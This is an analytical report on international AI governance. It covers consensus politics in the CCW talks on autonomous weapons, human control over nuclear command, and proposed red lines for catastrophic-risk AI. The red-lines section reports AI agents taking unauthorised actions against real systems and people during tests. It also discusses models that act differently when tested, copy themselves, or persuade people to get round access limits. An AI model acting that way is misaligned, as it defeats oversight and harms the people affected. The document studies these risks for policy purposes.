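Reports of the conference agree that Russia resisted the most, but differ on how much other countries resisted. Reuters wrote that the United States, Russia and Israel all opposed binding rules, but that Russia's opposition weakened the final outcome. The Associated Press reported that activists accused both Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and that advocacy groups blamed the week's obstruction largely on Russia. One diplomat told AFP that "only one delegation" was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries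 stood behind Russia.

Most of this is consistent if one distinguishes opposing a treaty from blocking the word "negotiate" on the last night. Three governments clearly opposed a treaty, as their October votes show. Perhaps only one blocked the word for most of the week, although Thöni spoke of "some countries". A government that agrees with a determined objector can stay silent and let the other take the blame, so its silence is no evidence that it would have accepted the text.

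The states that resisted did not all resist the same thing:

| State | What it resisted | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Any new prohibition or restriction | Existing law applies in full and needs no adaptation, and states should first agree on terms |
| United States | A new treaty, for which it proposed optional recommendations instead | States should apply existing law through testing, legal review and procedures for use |
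| Israel | Binding rules | Whether a weapon is lawful depends on how people use it and what part they play, not on autonomy alone |
| India | An early end to deliberation | The technology is changing quickly, and rules should not stigmatise it or impede legitimate research |
| Singapore | A premature treaty | A treaty without the states that can build the weapons would hardly be effective |

Konstantin Vorontsov of the Russian foreign ministry gave the conference his government's reasons. The accounts of the American proposal and the Israeli reasoning come from Kommersant's interview with Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the ministry's diplomatic academy. Kozyulin has an interest in showing that other states share Russia's position, but his account of the American proposal is consistent with what the United States itself said in September. Kommersant also lists Britain, Türkiye, South Korea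 and Japan as sceptical of binding limits.

Kozyulin's best argument is that states should agree on the subject and scope of a treaty before they set a date for signing it. He says Russia does not reject all rules for autonomous weapons, but fears that restrictions meant for "killer robots" would also cover highly automated systems that armies already own. His demand was reasonable in 2023 but weaker in November 2026, because Russia had by then joined a consensus on what the weapons are, in wording that expressly leaves room to exclude some types. The main question still open was which of them to prohibit, and states usually settle that by negotiating.

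India's position has shifted, at least in public. Human Rights Watch listed India among the four main obstacles in 2021, but it was not among the five opponents in October 2026, and the November reports do not name it as an obstacle. However, in September it asked for a mandate to "continue deliberations", so its support for a negotiation is far from certain.

### How one refusal limits everyone

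Suppose 127 parties prefer a binding protocol to further talks, and further talks to none. The one remaining party prefers further talks, could tolerate an end to them, and will not accept a protocol. Under majority voting, the 127 get their protocol. Under consensus, neither side can impose its first choice by voting, but only the 127 are asking for a change. Both sides prefer talks to nothing, so they agree to keep talking. The result would be the same if 100 parties wanted a protocol and 28 refused one.

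In this way, one government's limit restricts what all the others can do together in the CCW. Brazil and Ireland also had vetoes, and each had called a simple extension unacceptable, but a veto would only have let the group's mandate lapse without a replacement.

The supporters' threats were hard to believe by Schelling's standard. On the last night Meyer told journalists that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands", and that doing so would be terrible for the world. He was probably sincere, but he was also telling Russia that Brazil would accept a weak mandate rather than none. Brazil can fairly say it kept its word, since an order to "elaborate" an instrument is more than a renewal of the old mandate. The ambiguity of "elaborate" helped both sides claim they had held firm.

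The 127 supporters would have a stronger bargaining position if they preferred writing a treaty among themselves to continuing talks in the CCW. Further talks would then not be enough to keep them there, and the objector would have to choose between a protocol whose text it can influence and a treaty that others write without it. Russia's statement in September that using other forums would be "counterproductive" suggests that it takes this possibility seriously.

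### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The main reason to stay in the CCW is that it includes the leading military powers. Singapore made this point most directly when it called a binding instrument the "gold standard" but said a premature one would not deserve that name. Britain and Singapore also value the CCW's mix of legal, military and technical experts.

Some supporters of a treaty praise the CCW, as do opponents of prohibitions, who have an obvious interest in a forum where they hold a veto. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate in November but warned against moving the subject elsewhere, arguing that competing forums would deepen the divisions among states. Brazil thought the CCW offered the best path to meaningful rules but added that the goal "cannot be indefinitely postponed".

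There are two arguments for leaving. The first is the lack of progress. Human Rights Watch argued after the 2021 conference that states needed "a different avenue", and five more years of work have not produced a mandate to negotiate. After the November conference, some observers and former military officials also told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider another process. The second argument is that a treaty among willing states could contain the prohibitions its members want, without deletions on the last day to satisfy governments that may never join. Supporters of the mine and cluster-munition bans took this approach.

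Such a treaty might also affect states that don't join, by making the weapons disreputable or leading banks and manufacturers to avoid them, but both effects are uncertain where an army thinks it needs the weapons to survive. Like Canada and Australia under the mine ban, the treaty's members would have to work out how far they may help allied forces that still use the weapons.

One route between these two is Article 8 of the CCW, which Panama pointed to in September and which a working paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore includes among its options. Any party may propose a new protocol under the article, and if a majority agrees, the UN secretary-general must convene a conference to consider it. A majority could thus open negotiations over Russia's objection. It probably could not finish them, because the article requires states to adopt the protocol in the same manner as the convention,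 which they adopted by consensus.

States have bypassed a consensus rule before by taking a finished text to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the adoption of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to three. Kozyulin cites the treaty as a warning because he thinks it achieved little in practice. His doubt about its effects is reasonable, since Russia never joined and the United States signed but did not ratify. However, China, which abstained in the vote, joined in 2020, so states that stay out at first may join later.

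The 2013 precedent favours using the next two years in the CCW to write as complete a text as possible, while preparing to take it elsewhere. Supporters lose little by this if they set a date for leaving and keep to it, but they lose a great deal if they accept another extension in 2028. South Africa's fear of fragmentation should be taken seriously, but a credible plan to leave may persuade a reluctant government to settle inside the CCW.

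### An ordinary compromise or a rotten one?

What follows is the author's own reasoning. It applies Margalit's criteria to a kind of decision for which he did not design them.

The November decision was a compromise in his sense, though a lopsided one. Its supporters gave up the word "negotiate" and any promise of binding force. The opponents accepted that there would be an instrument, that two years would be set aside for drafting it, and that its legal form would be left open, which some of them would have preferred to settle. No party was coerced. Threatening to withhold consensus may be irritating, but every party accepted the right to withhold it when joining the CCW.

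To be rotten, the November decision would also have to establish or maintain a political order of systematic cruelty and humiliation. It does not authorise any weapon or repeal any rule. Any state can still ban autonomous weapons at home, and any group of states can sign a treaty on them at any time. The slave-trade clause in the US Constitution prevented people who might have acted from doing so, whereas the November decision at most gives them an excuse to wait.

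On the evidence so far, then, the deal was ordinary, and possibly a poor one. The verdict would change only if all of the following were true:

- Some government uses autonomous weapons, or will soon use them, to hold down a population through lasting cruelty and humiliation.
- The decision helps to sustain that rule, either by delaying a prohibition that would have restrained the government or by making its weapons respectable.
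- The states that agreed knew this in November 2026, or should have known it from what was then in front of them.
- Refusing the deal would not have led to much worse cruelty and humiliation. (Margalit's lectures allow this exception, but his book does not.)

The second condition is the hardest to meet. A government that would police a subject people with automatic guns is unlikely to join a treaty banning such guns, so delaying the treaty may make little difference to that government's victims. Delay would matter more if a ban could cut off the supply of components, or if a group of states had been about to conclude a treaty and dropped it because of the November mandate. Reports of the conference mention calls for another process, but not a group of states that was about to conclude a treaty.

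Margalit condemned the Munich agreement because of who signed it. The same test would be a quicker way to condemn a CCW decision if one of the 128 parties rejects shared humanity altogether. But it would condemn every consensus decision the CCW takes while that government is a party, including decisions to clear unexploded bombs. Either no current party fits the description, or the test is too blunt for a forum that admits nearly every government.

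His one-generation limit raises a more serious doubt. A state could accept a two-year extension in good faith because the wait is short, and it could accept further extensions in 2028 and 2030 for the same reason. Each extension would pass the test alone, but a child born when the talks began in 2014 would be an adult before they produced a rule. Anyone applying the limit therefore has to count from the start of the talks and ask at each renewal whether the people most exposed to these weapons have a real prospect of seeing the prohibition.

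## Keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons human

Rival powers have come closer to agreeing on AI in nuclear command than on autonomous weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) that the United States and China had never made this statement before. Britain, France and the United States had promised something similar in 2022, and Russia described its practice in comparable terms in 2026.

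A year after the Lima meeting, the UN General Assembly called for human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the resolution, and China abstained. The Lima statement covers much less of the process that leads to a launch than the resolution does, so these votes contradict it less than they appear to.

### What the governments affirmed

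Britain, France and the United States made the 2022 promise in a paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits them to pursue disarmament. They said they would maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The promise covers the warning and advice that inform a leader's decision, as well as the launch that executes it. But it applies only to "critical" actions, and each government decides for itself which those are.

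The Lima sentence is shorter and covers only the decision. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting, and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines*, which compares the two accounts, called the sentence the one notable development in an American account that largely repeated the previous year's.

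Neither statement is a treaty, but international law can still hold a state to a promise it makes on its own. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the court looks for a clear intention to be bound, and neither text shows one. The 2022 paper describes a long-standing policy, which a government can normally revise. The Lima statement was weaker still because it only affirmed a "need", and Biden had only two months left in office at the time.

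### From warning to launch

Countries organise nuclear command differently and keep much of it secret, but the process has roughly six steps. Satellites and radars detect signs of a possible attack. Officers assess whether it is real. Commanders advise the leader on how to respond, and the leader decides. Staff then authenticate the order and send it to the forces, and crews launch the weapons. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so after the first three steps the leader may have less than ten minutes to decide.

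The table shows where AI could enter and how the two statements would apply, on a plain reading of their words.

| Step | Possible use of AI | Lima statement, 2024 | British, French and American paper, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells missile plumes from fires and sunlight | Allowed | Allowed if people stay in control of anything critical |
| Assessment | Combines sensor data and intelligence into a probability of attack | Allowed | Same |
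| Advice | Ranks responses and predicts the enemy's reply | Allowed | Same |
| Decision | Orders an attack without a human | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Order | Finds a route for the message through damaged networks | Allowed | Allowed if people stay in control of anything critical |
| Launch | Fires the weapons, without a crew, once a leader has given the order | Arguably allowed | Ruled out, if launching counts as critical |

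The Lima statement clearly restricts only one of the six steps, and few people want to give that one to a machine. Most of the disputed uses are in the other five.

A Soviet false alarm shows how much the steps before a decision to retaliate matter. On 26 September 1983, satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile plumes. The Lima wording would have allowed software to do Petrov's entire job, as long as a human still decided whether to retaliate. The software might have recognised the sunlight, or it might have passed the warning on as genuine.

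Leaders may also misunderstand how reliable a warning is. Imagine software that detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, false alarms will outnumber true ones by about ten to one, so an alarm has only a 9 per cent chance of being real. The chance would be higher in a crisis, when an attack is more likely. A leader who hears only that the system catches 99 per cent of attacks may conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real.

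Using AI to speed up assessment in these steps would give the leader more time to think, as its defenders can argue, if governments left the saved minutes to the leader. But governments might use that time to respond sooner instead. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (Deen, 2026) reports the fear that AI will speed up decisions to the pace of machines.

The word "decision" is ambiguous because a leader can decide in advance. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), David Hoffman described Perimeter, a Soviet system that the leadership could switch on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a bunker could order the surviving missiles to launch. By Hoffman's account, Soviet planners considered a version without the crew and rejected it. A government that built a crewless version today could argue that a human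 made the decision by switching it on. Israel made a similar argument about autonomous weapons, saying that people can exercise judgment earlier, through a system's design.

### The General Assembly's demand

*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution sponsored by Mexico, "demands" that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems". This demand covers all six steps, although "oversight" could mean little more than watching a screen. The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025, but it does not bind anyone, despite the word "demands".

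The Assembly's First Committee had approved the draft in November by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The committee approved a broader resolution on military AI the same day by 166 to five, which means that many governments willing to discuss military AI in general would not support this demand. The final vote was 118 to nine, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations listed the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not on that list but must have abstained, since RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, records that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained.

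RSIS attributed the votes to the nuclear states' continuing concern about outside regulation of how they use these weapons. The United States and China may also have voted as they did because the demand goes far beyond the Lima sentence. That difference in scope explains the British and French votes less well, since their own promise already covered "informing and executing". Britain and France may have objected to the word "demands", to the request to publish doctrine, or to the statement that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee that nobody uses them.

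The United States voted against the resolution under Donald Trump, but opposing a broader text does not withdraw the Lima statement. The resolution takes note of that statement and urges other governments to make similar ones. It attributes the 2022 wording to France and Britain alone, perhaps only because the drafters had already mentioned the United States in the previous paragraph. China's abstention does not repeat or retract what Xi affirmed.

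The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. In the meantime, its supporters tried to get similar wording into the outcome of the NPT review conference.

### The 2026 review conference

Before the conference opened in New York on 27 April, supporters had reason for optimism. In February the European Leadership Network (2026) had urged the five nuclear-weapon states to issue a joint statement supporting fail-safe measures, which guard against unauthorised or mistaken use. Russia then submitted a national report, stating that it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" at all times and calling this approach "an absolute constant". *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary that quotes the report, describes this as apparently the first Russian statement of its kind and expresses hope that it would open the way to agreement.

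Russia's wording covers the whole field of nuclear weapons. But human involvement can be "decisive" even if machines do much of the other work, and the report describes Russia's current practice without committing Russia to continue it.

The second revision of the draft outcome called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapon systems. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, supported some version of this, as did Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea. Russia called the reference unnecessary (Sethi and Samudra, 2026, *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*). The third revision, issued on 21 May, replaced the reference with a mention of "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" (Elbahtimy, 2026, *One Day To Go*).

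Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip. If so, these states do not treat human control as a non-negotiable limit. The evidence for this conclusion is thin. IDN-InDepthNews, a news agency, reported that Russia alone had opposed the AI wording in earlier drafts. The American delegate later said that his government had been ready to accept the fourth revision, which also omitted human control, but this shows only that the United States did not insist on including it. Russia may be committed to keeping humans in control in practice while refusing to let other states make that an obligation, in which case the limit would be non-negotiable politically but not legally.

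Dropping the wording on human control did not produce an agreement. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, never put the final draft forward for adoption. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that this was the third review conference in a row to fail. Viet told reporters that a line saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons was "a very important reason", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Because he did not ask for a decision, it is unclear whether any supporter of human control would have rejected the document for omitting the wording.

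Non-nuclear states have continued to press for human control without the nuclear powers. In December 2026, 75 countries called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons fully under human control and warned of the risks of adding AI to command systems, according to ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet. They did so at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which entered into force in January 2021. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

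### Making the promise binding

Negotiators would first have to settle which steps a treaty covers. The narrowest version would make the Lima sentence binding. A wider one could require people to assess every warning, two independent kinds of sensor to confirm it, and an authorised person to approve each launch during the crisis itself. The last requirement would rule out an uncrewed version of Perimeter.

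The nuclear powers should find the narrow version easy to accept, because it would require only what they say they already do. A future president can drop the Lima statement without telling anyone, whereas a treaty with a withdrawal clause would require notice. That notice would matter to rivals, because a government that suspects its enemy of automating retaliation has to worry about a malfunction and may shorten its own procedures in response. Schelling's reasoning about "no gas" also supports the narrow version, since "no machine may order a nuclear attack" is easier to recognise than a limit on how much a machine may advise.

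No government could easily check that the others were complying. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the software that controls it. An inspector who watched two officers turn their keys in an exercise would not know whether a wartime launch would require the keys. The wider version would be even harder to check, because it depends on how carefully people question a computer's output.

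The need for secrecy makes this worse, because an enemy who learned how a state assesses warnings could use the knowledge to fool its sensors or to attack before it could respond. The General Assembly's resolution allows for secrecy by asking states only for voluntary information, "without prejudice to national security". A treaty could do the same, but its members would then have to take one another's word. Such a treaty might still be worth having, since the Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectors, though the Soviet biological weapons programme showed that a promise alone may do little to restrain a state.

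Some opponents of nuclear weapons worry instead that a treaty on human control would make the weapons look acceptable as long as a person fires them. The resolution's drafters tried to avoid this by writing that measures to reduce nuclear risk "are not a substitute for nuclear disarmament".

The most serious military objection is that requiring a human decision could prevent retaliation. A nuclear force deters an attack only if it can strike back after one. This matters most to a state that has ruled out striking first, as China did in a 2019 white paper reproduced in *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). If such a state fears that an enemy could kill its leaders and cut its communications within minutes, an automatic response may look like the only way to guarantee retaliation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made this kind of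 argument for the United States in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), which proposed an automated system with responses chosen by leaders in advance.

People can do much of this without such a system. British prime ministers write letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters share a weakness with Perimeter, since the prime minister decides without knowing the circumstances, but a commander at sea can still look for signs that the country has survived. A state whose weapons are all on land, within reach of a first strike, does not have that option, so it would have the strongest reason to refuse a binding rule.

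## Proposed prohibitions on catastrophic-risk AI

Prohibitions on catastrophic-risk AI would mainly restrict a handful of private companies, mostly in the United States and China, whereas a rule on nuclear command would restrict the nine nuclear-armed governments. These companies build the general-purpose models that might help someone make a weapon or might escape human control. Scientists and campaigners have written most of the proposed limits, and governments have not yet put them into an international agreement.

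### The Beijing statement

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five red lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- have the ability to copy or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help
- take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence"
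- "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological or chemical weapons
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines

Three of these lines limit what a system is able to do, so a developer could cross them by building it, before it did any harm. The scientists therefore put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show by tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems stayed within the lines. They also wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs. A country would have access to world markets only if an international audit found that its rules met the shared standard. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement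 on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* repeated that developers must satisfy their national authorities.

Somebody would have to decide how much influence is "undue" and how large an increase is "substantial." The line on self-improvement also lets a company allow a model to improve itself as long as people approve and assist. That makes it a rule about procedure, and a company in a hurry could approve each step without much thought.

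The scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials the next day. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the organisers' side, reports that the officials were enthusiastic, but their enthusiasm did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

### The Global Call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

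The campaign defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". It gives examples but does not endorse any particular line, leaving the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. As a result, someone who wants to ban only automated nuclear launches could sign the Call alongside someone who wants to stop companies from building self-improving systems.

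The organisers suggested steps for 2026. States could endorse a few initial red lines at a summit in India in February, and a UN meeting in Geneva in July could produce a list of clear, verifiable ones. By the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing governments would start them.

By December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement. On 23 November, just over five weeks before the deadline, António Guterres was still asking them to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The campaign has had more success in getting the idea discussed. It reports contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops in its first six months. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, a body of national parliaments,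 also put extreme AI risks and the Call on the programme of a Geneva session.

### Six domains and what could be proved

The organisers say that the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. However, they helped choose who attended, which weakens this as evidence of agreement. One of the workshops they count, held in London in December 2025, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the record of that session, has a similar list of seven domains that adds critical infrastructure and human rights. It also warns that the specific red lines discussed there "do not represent full consensus", so there seems to be more agreement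 on the risks than on what to prohibit.

A court or inspector can enforce a prohibition only if someone can show that it was broken. The table pairs rules that would meet this test fairly well with rules that would not. Some are simplified versions of proposals from the Call or the London session, and others are illustrations.

| Domain | Breach easier to show | Breach harder to show |
|---|---|---|
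| Mass manipulation | Running a chatbot that passes as human without telling users | Using highly persuasive AI to manipulate a population |
| Children's safety | Releasing a model that generates child sexual abuse images | Releasing a chatbot that stunts children's social development |
| Loss of control | Letting a model change its own parameters while it runs | Building a system that pursues hidden goals |
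| CBRN weapons | Releasing a model that gives testers a working recipe for a listed nerve agent | Substantially increasing someone's ability to design a weapon |
| Offensive cyber | Publishing an agent that can take over a test copy of a protected power grid | Publishing one that finds software flaws faster than defenders repair them |
| Autonomous weapons | Exceeding a fixed number of attacks without new authorisation | Using a weapon without meaningful human control |

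Sexual images of children are the clearest case. A regulator can test whether a released model generates them, and a single image proves that it does, although the testers need legal permission because making such images is usually a crime. Psychological harm is much harder to prove. Participants in London pointed out that it varies from child to child and often appears late, so if the industry demands quantitative evidence before it acts, it may never have to do anything.

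Researchers can measure a system's persuasiveness in experiments. But the Call's example of a rule on persuasion also applies only if someone uses the system to manipulate large populations, and election campaigns already try to persuade millions of people at once. The London participants could not agree on what counts as "material" manipulation. A rule against undisclosed impersonation avoids that dispute, because a transcript shows whether a chatbot identified itself as a machine.

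For CBRN weapons, researchers can run an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without. This shows whether the model helps, but not when the help becomes "substantial". Several participants in London preferred to extend the existing weapons treaties to AI through court rulings rather than negotiate a new treaty that might be weaker. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments promise never to help anyone make chemical weapons. It is an open question whether a government breaks this promise by letting a careless company release a model that provides such help.

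The Call's example of a cyber prohibition would ban the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. The word "uncontrolled" matters because defenders want the same ability to find weaknesses in their own networks. One of the Call's minimum cases is a system that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Under that test, a legal model could become illegal because other companies took longer to fix their software.

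Real incidents would also leave room for argument. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each described AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. The Beijing line concerns the *ability* to cause serious losses, so an attack that did little damage could still be evidence of a breach, though the developer could answer that the agent was incapable of anything worse.

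Loss of control is the hardest domain in which to write prohibitions. A system might behave well because it detects that it is being tested, so a clean result would not prove compliance. Rules about what the developer does are easier to write. The London participants discussed outright bans on models that update their own parameters while running and on giving advanced models direct access to the hardware that hosts them. Accurate logs would show a breach of either ban. But participants noted that companies already use AI to help train and improve AI, so any limit on how much they may do this will look arbitrary. They also noted that a capable model might get round a ban on access by persuading a person to act for it.

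Autonomous weapons raise the questions about human control that CCW delegates have argued over for years.

In each domain, drafters could write a rule whose violation an investigator could prove, but that rule would usually cover less than the harm people fear. Even if all governments obeyed every rule in the middle column, they could still have reason to fear each other's AI.

### One rule drafted both ways

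A use-based limit prohibits doing something with an AI system. A capability-based limit prohibits building or releasing a system that can do something, whatever anyone uses it for. Here is a rule about biological weapons in both forms:

- *Use-based:* Nobody may use an AI system to help make a biological weapon.
- *Capability-based:* Nobody may release an AI system that could guide a person without laboratory training through making a biological weapon.

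Suppose a company releases a model for designing vaccines that could also guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, but nobody has asked it to do so. The company has broken the capability-based rule but not the use-based one. Now suppose a trained virologist plans an attack and uses an ordinary chatbot to correct the grammar in his notes. He has arguably broken the use-based rule, but the chatbot's maker has broken neither rule.

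An inspector can apply a capability-based rule before anyone is hurt, and needs to watch only a few developers instead of many millions of users. A use-based rule would punish a virologist who misused a model only after an epidemic had started. This makes capability-based limits attractive where one violation could be catastrophic. But they also take a useful vaccine tool from people who would never misuse it. Developers also don't always know what their models can do, and a user may give a model new abilities by connecting it to other software.

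A capability-based limit is stricter than the general-purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a developer could not cite a peaceful purpose as a defense. It is closer to how the chair of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) talks reads "is capable of" in the definition of autonomous weapons.

Prohibitions can also distinguish what a system can do from what it does unprompted. The World Economic Forum (2025) separates harmful uses by people from harmful autonomous behaviour, such as unauthorised self-replication. The Call groups behaviours with capabilities, though a rule on each would need different evidence. A regulator can show that a model is able to copy itself by testing it in a closed laboratory, but would have to find the copy to show that the model had done so without permission.

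### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

If many countries already banned the same dangerous AI abilities, diplomats could build a treaty from their laws. Schwab and colleagues looked for such bans in twenty "middle powers", jurisdictions with no frontier AI developer but some influence over how people use AI. The sample includes Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers read the original texts of laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills, and used fixed criteria to decide which ones addressed general-purpose AI. They recorded the rules they found and also where they had confirmed that no rule existed. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

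Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 targeted a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome, meaning a harmful result regardless of intent. About half of the use-based prohibitions were in binding law, compared with about a fifth of the capability-based ones. No prohibition defined a level of capability at which it would take effect. Only one concerned CBRN weapons, and none concerned offensive cyber capabilities. Most of the prohibitions on loss of control came from the United Arab Emirates, and some of these are in ethics instruments under which AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people.

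More than half of the 127 prohibitions do not specify who would notice a breach. Those that cover detection most often leave the regulated party to monitor itself. Absolute bans are the least likely to cover detection, and 27 of the 39 name no way to detect a violation. This is because they mostly appear in criminal laws and ethics charters, which depend on complaints and ordinary policing, while conditional bans more often belong to regulatory systems that already employ inspectors. Absolute bans may therefore be among the easiest to break unnoticed.

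Schwab and colleagues conclude that national practice largely could not serve as a basis for an international agreement on red lines, because it mostly addresses uses of AI, while the international debate is largely about capabilities. This contrast holds for the Beijing statement and for the most catastrophic risks, but it is less clear for the Call, which classifies six of its ten example red lines as uses, including nuclear launch, mass surveillance and impersonation. National laws also cover more of the public debate than the Call's six domains suggest, since eight prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, on practices such as scraping facial images, fall outside those domains.

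One long law can contain many prohibitions, and the counts don't measure how strictly governments enforce them. The researchers excluded defence, and their sample omits the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. They also chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. One author works for The Future Society, which helps run the Call, but the study's main finding is inconvenient for the campaign, so he seems to have little to gain by exaggerating it.

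Policy documents also address the same risk in incompatible ways. For loss of control, an assessment framework in New South Wales mentions limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches, India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice commits developers not to proceed under certain conditions. Diplomats could not merge these into one rule without first agreeing on what would trigger it.

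### What governments committed to in 2026

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives every country a voice, opened in Geneva in July. Johnson reports in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* that Guterres appealed there for worldwide controls and wider access to the technology, and said that any future agreement must put safety first. The Call's organisers had hoped the meeting would produce a list of red lines. Guterres's speeches in November suggest it did not, because he was still saying that governments needed to agree on basic standards.

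On 24 November, the UN chief told the Security Council that countries should use the Dialogue to agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A baseline could include a prohibition, but he described a framework for managing risks, which governments can do without banning the activities that cause them. He was firmer about weapons, saying that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons.

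The same week, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI over objections from the United States and the European Union. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a UN press release that puts the vote at 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, while Russian media reported 42 abstentions. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses. Neither report mentions a ban on developing any AI capability. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

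The United States and China made a separate commitment in September, after Donald Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American text established a "Super Intelligence" dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese text is nearly identical but refers to "AI" throughout. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the term does not limit the dialogue to systems that far exceed human ability. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. This is consistent with the announcements, because exchanging views does not oblige either side to stop doing anything.

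In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This plan to compare practices sets no minimum that either side must meet. Trump and Xi were due to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reported before the meeting.

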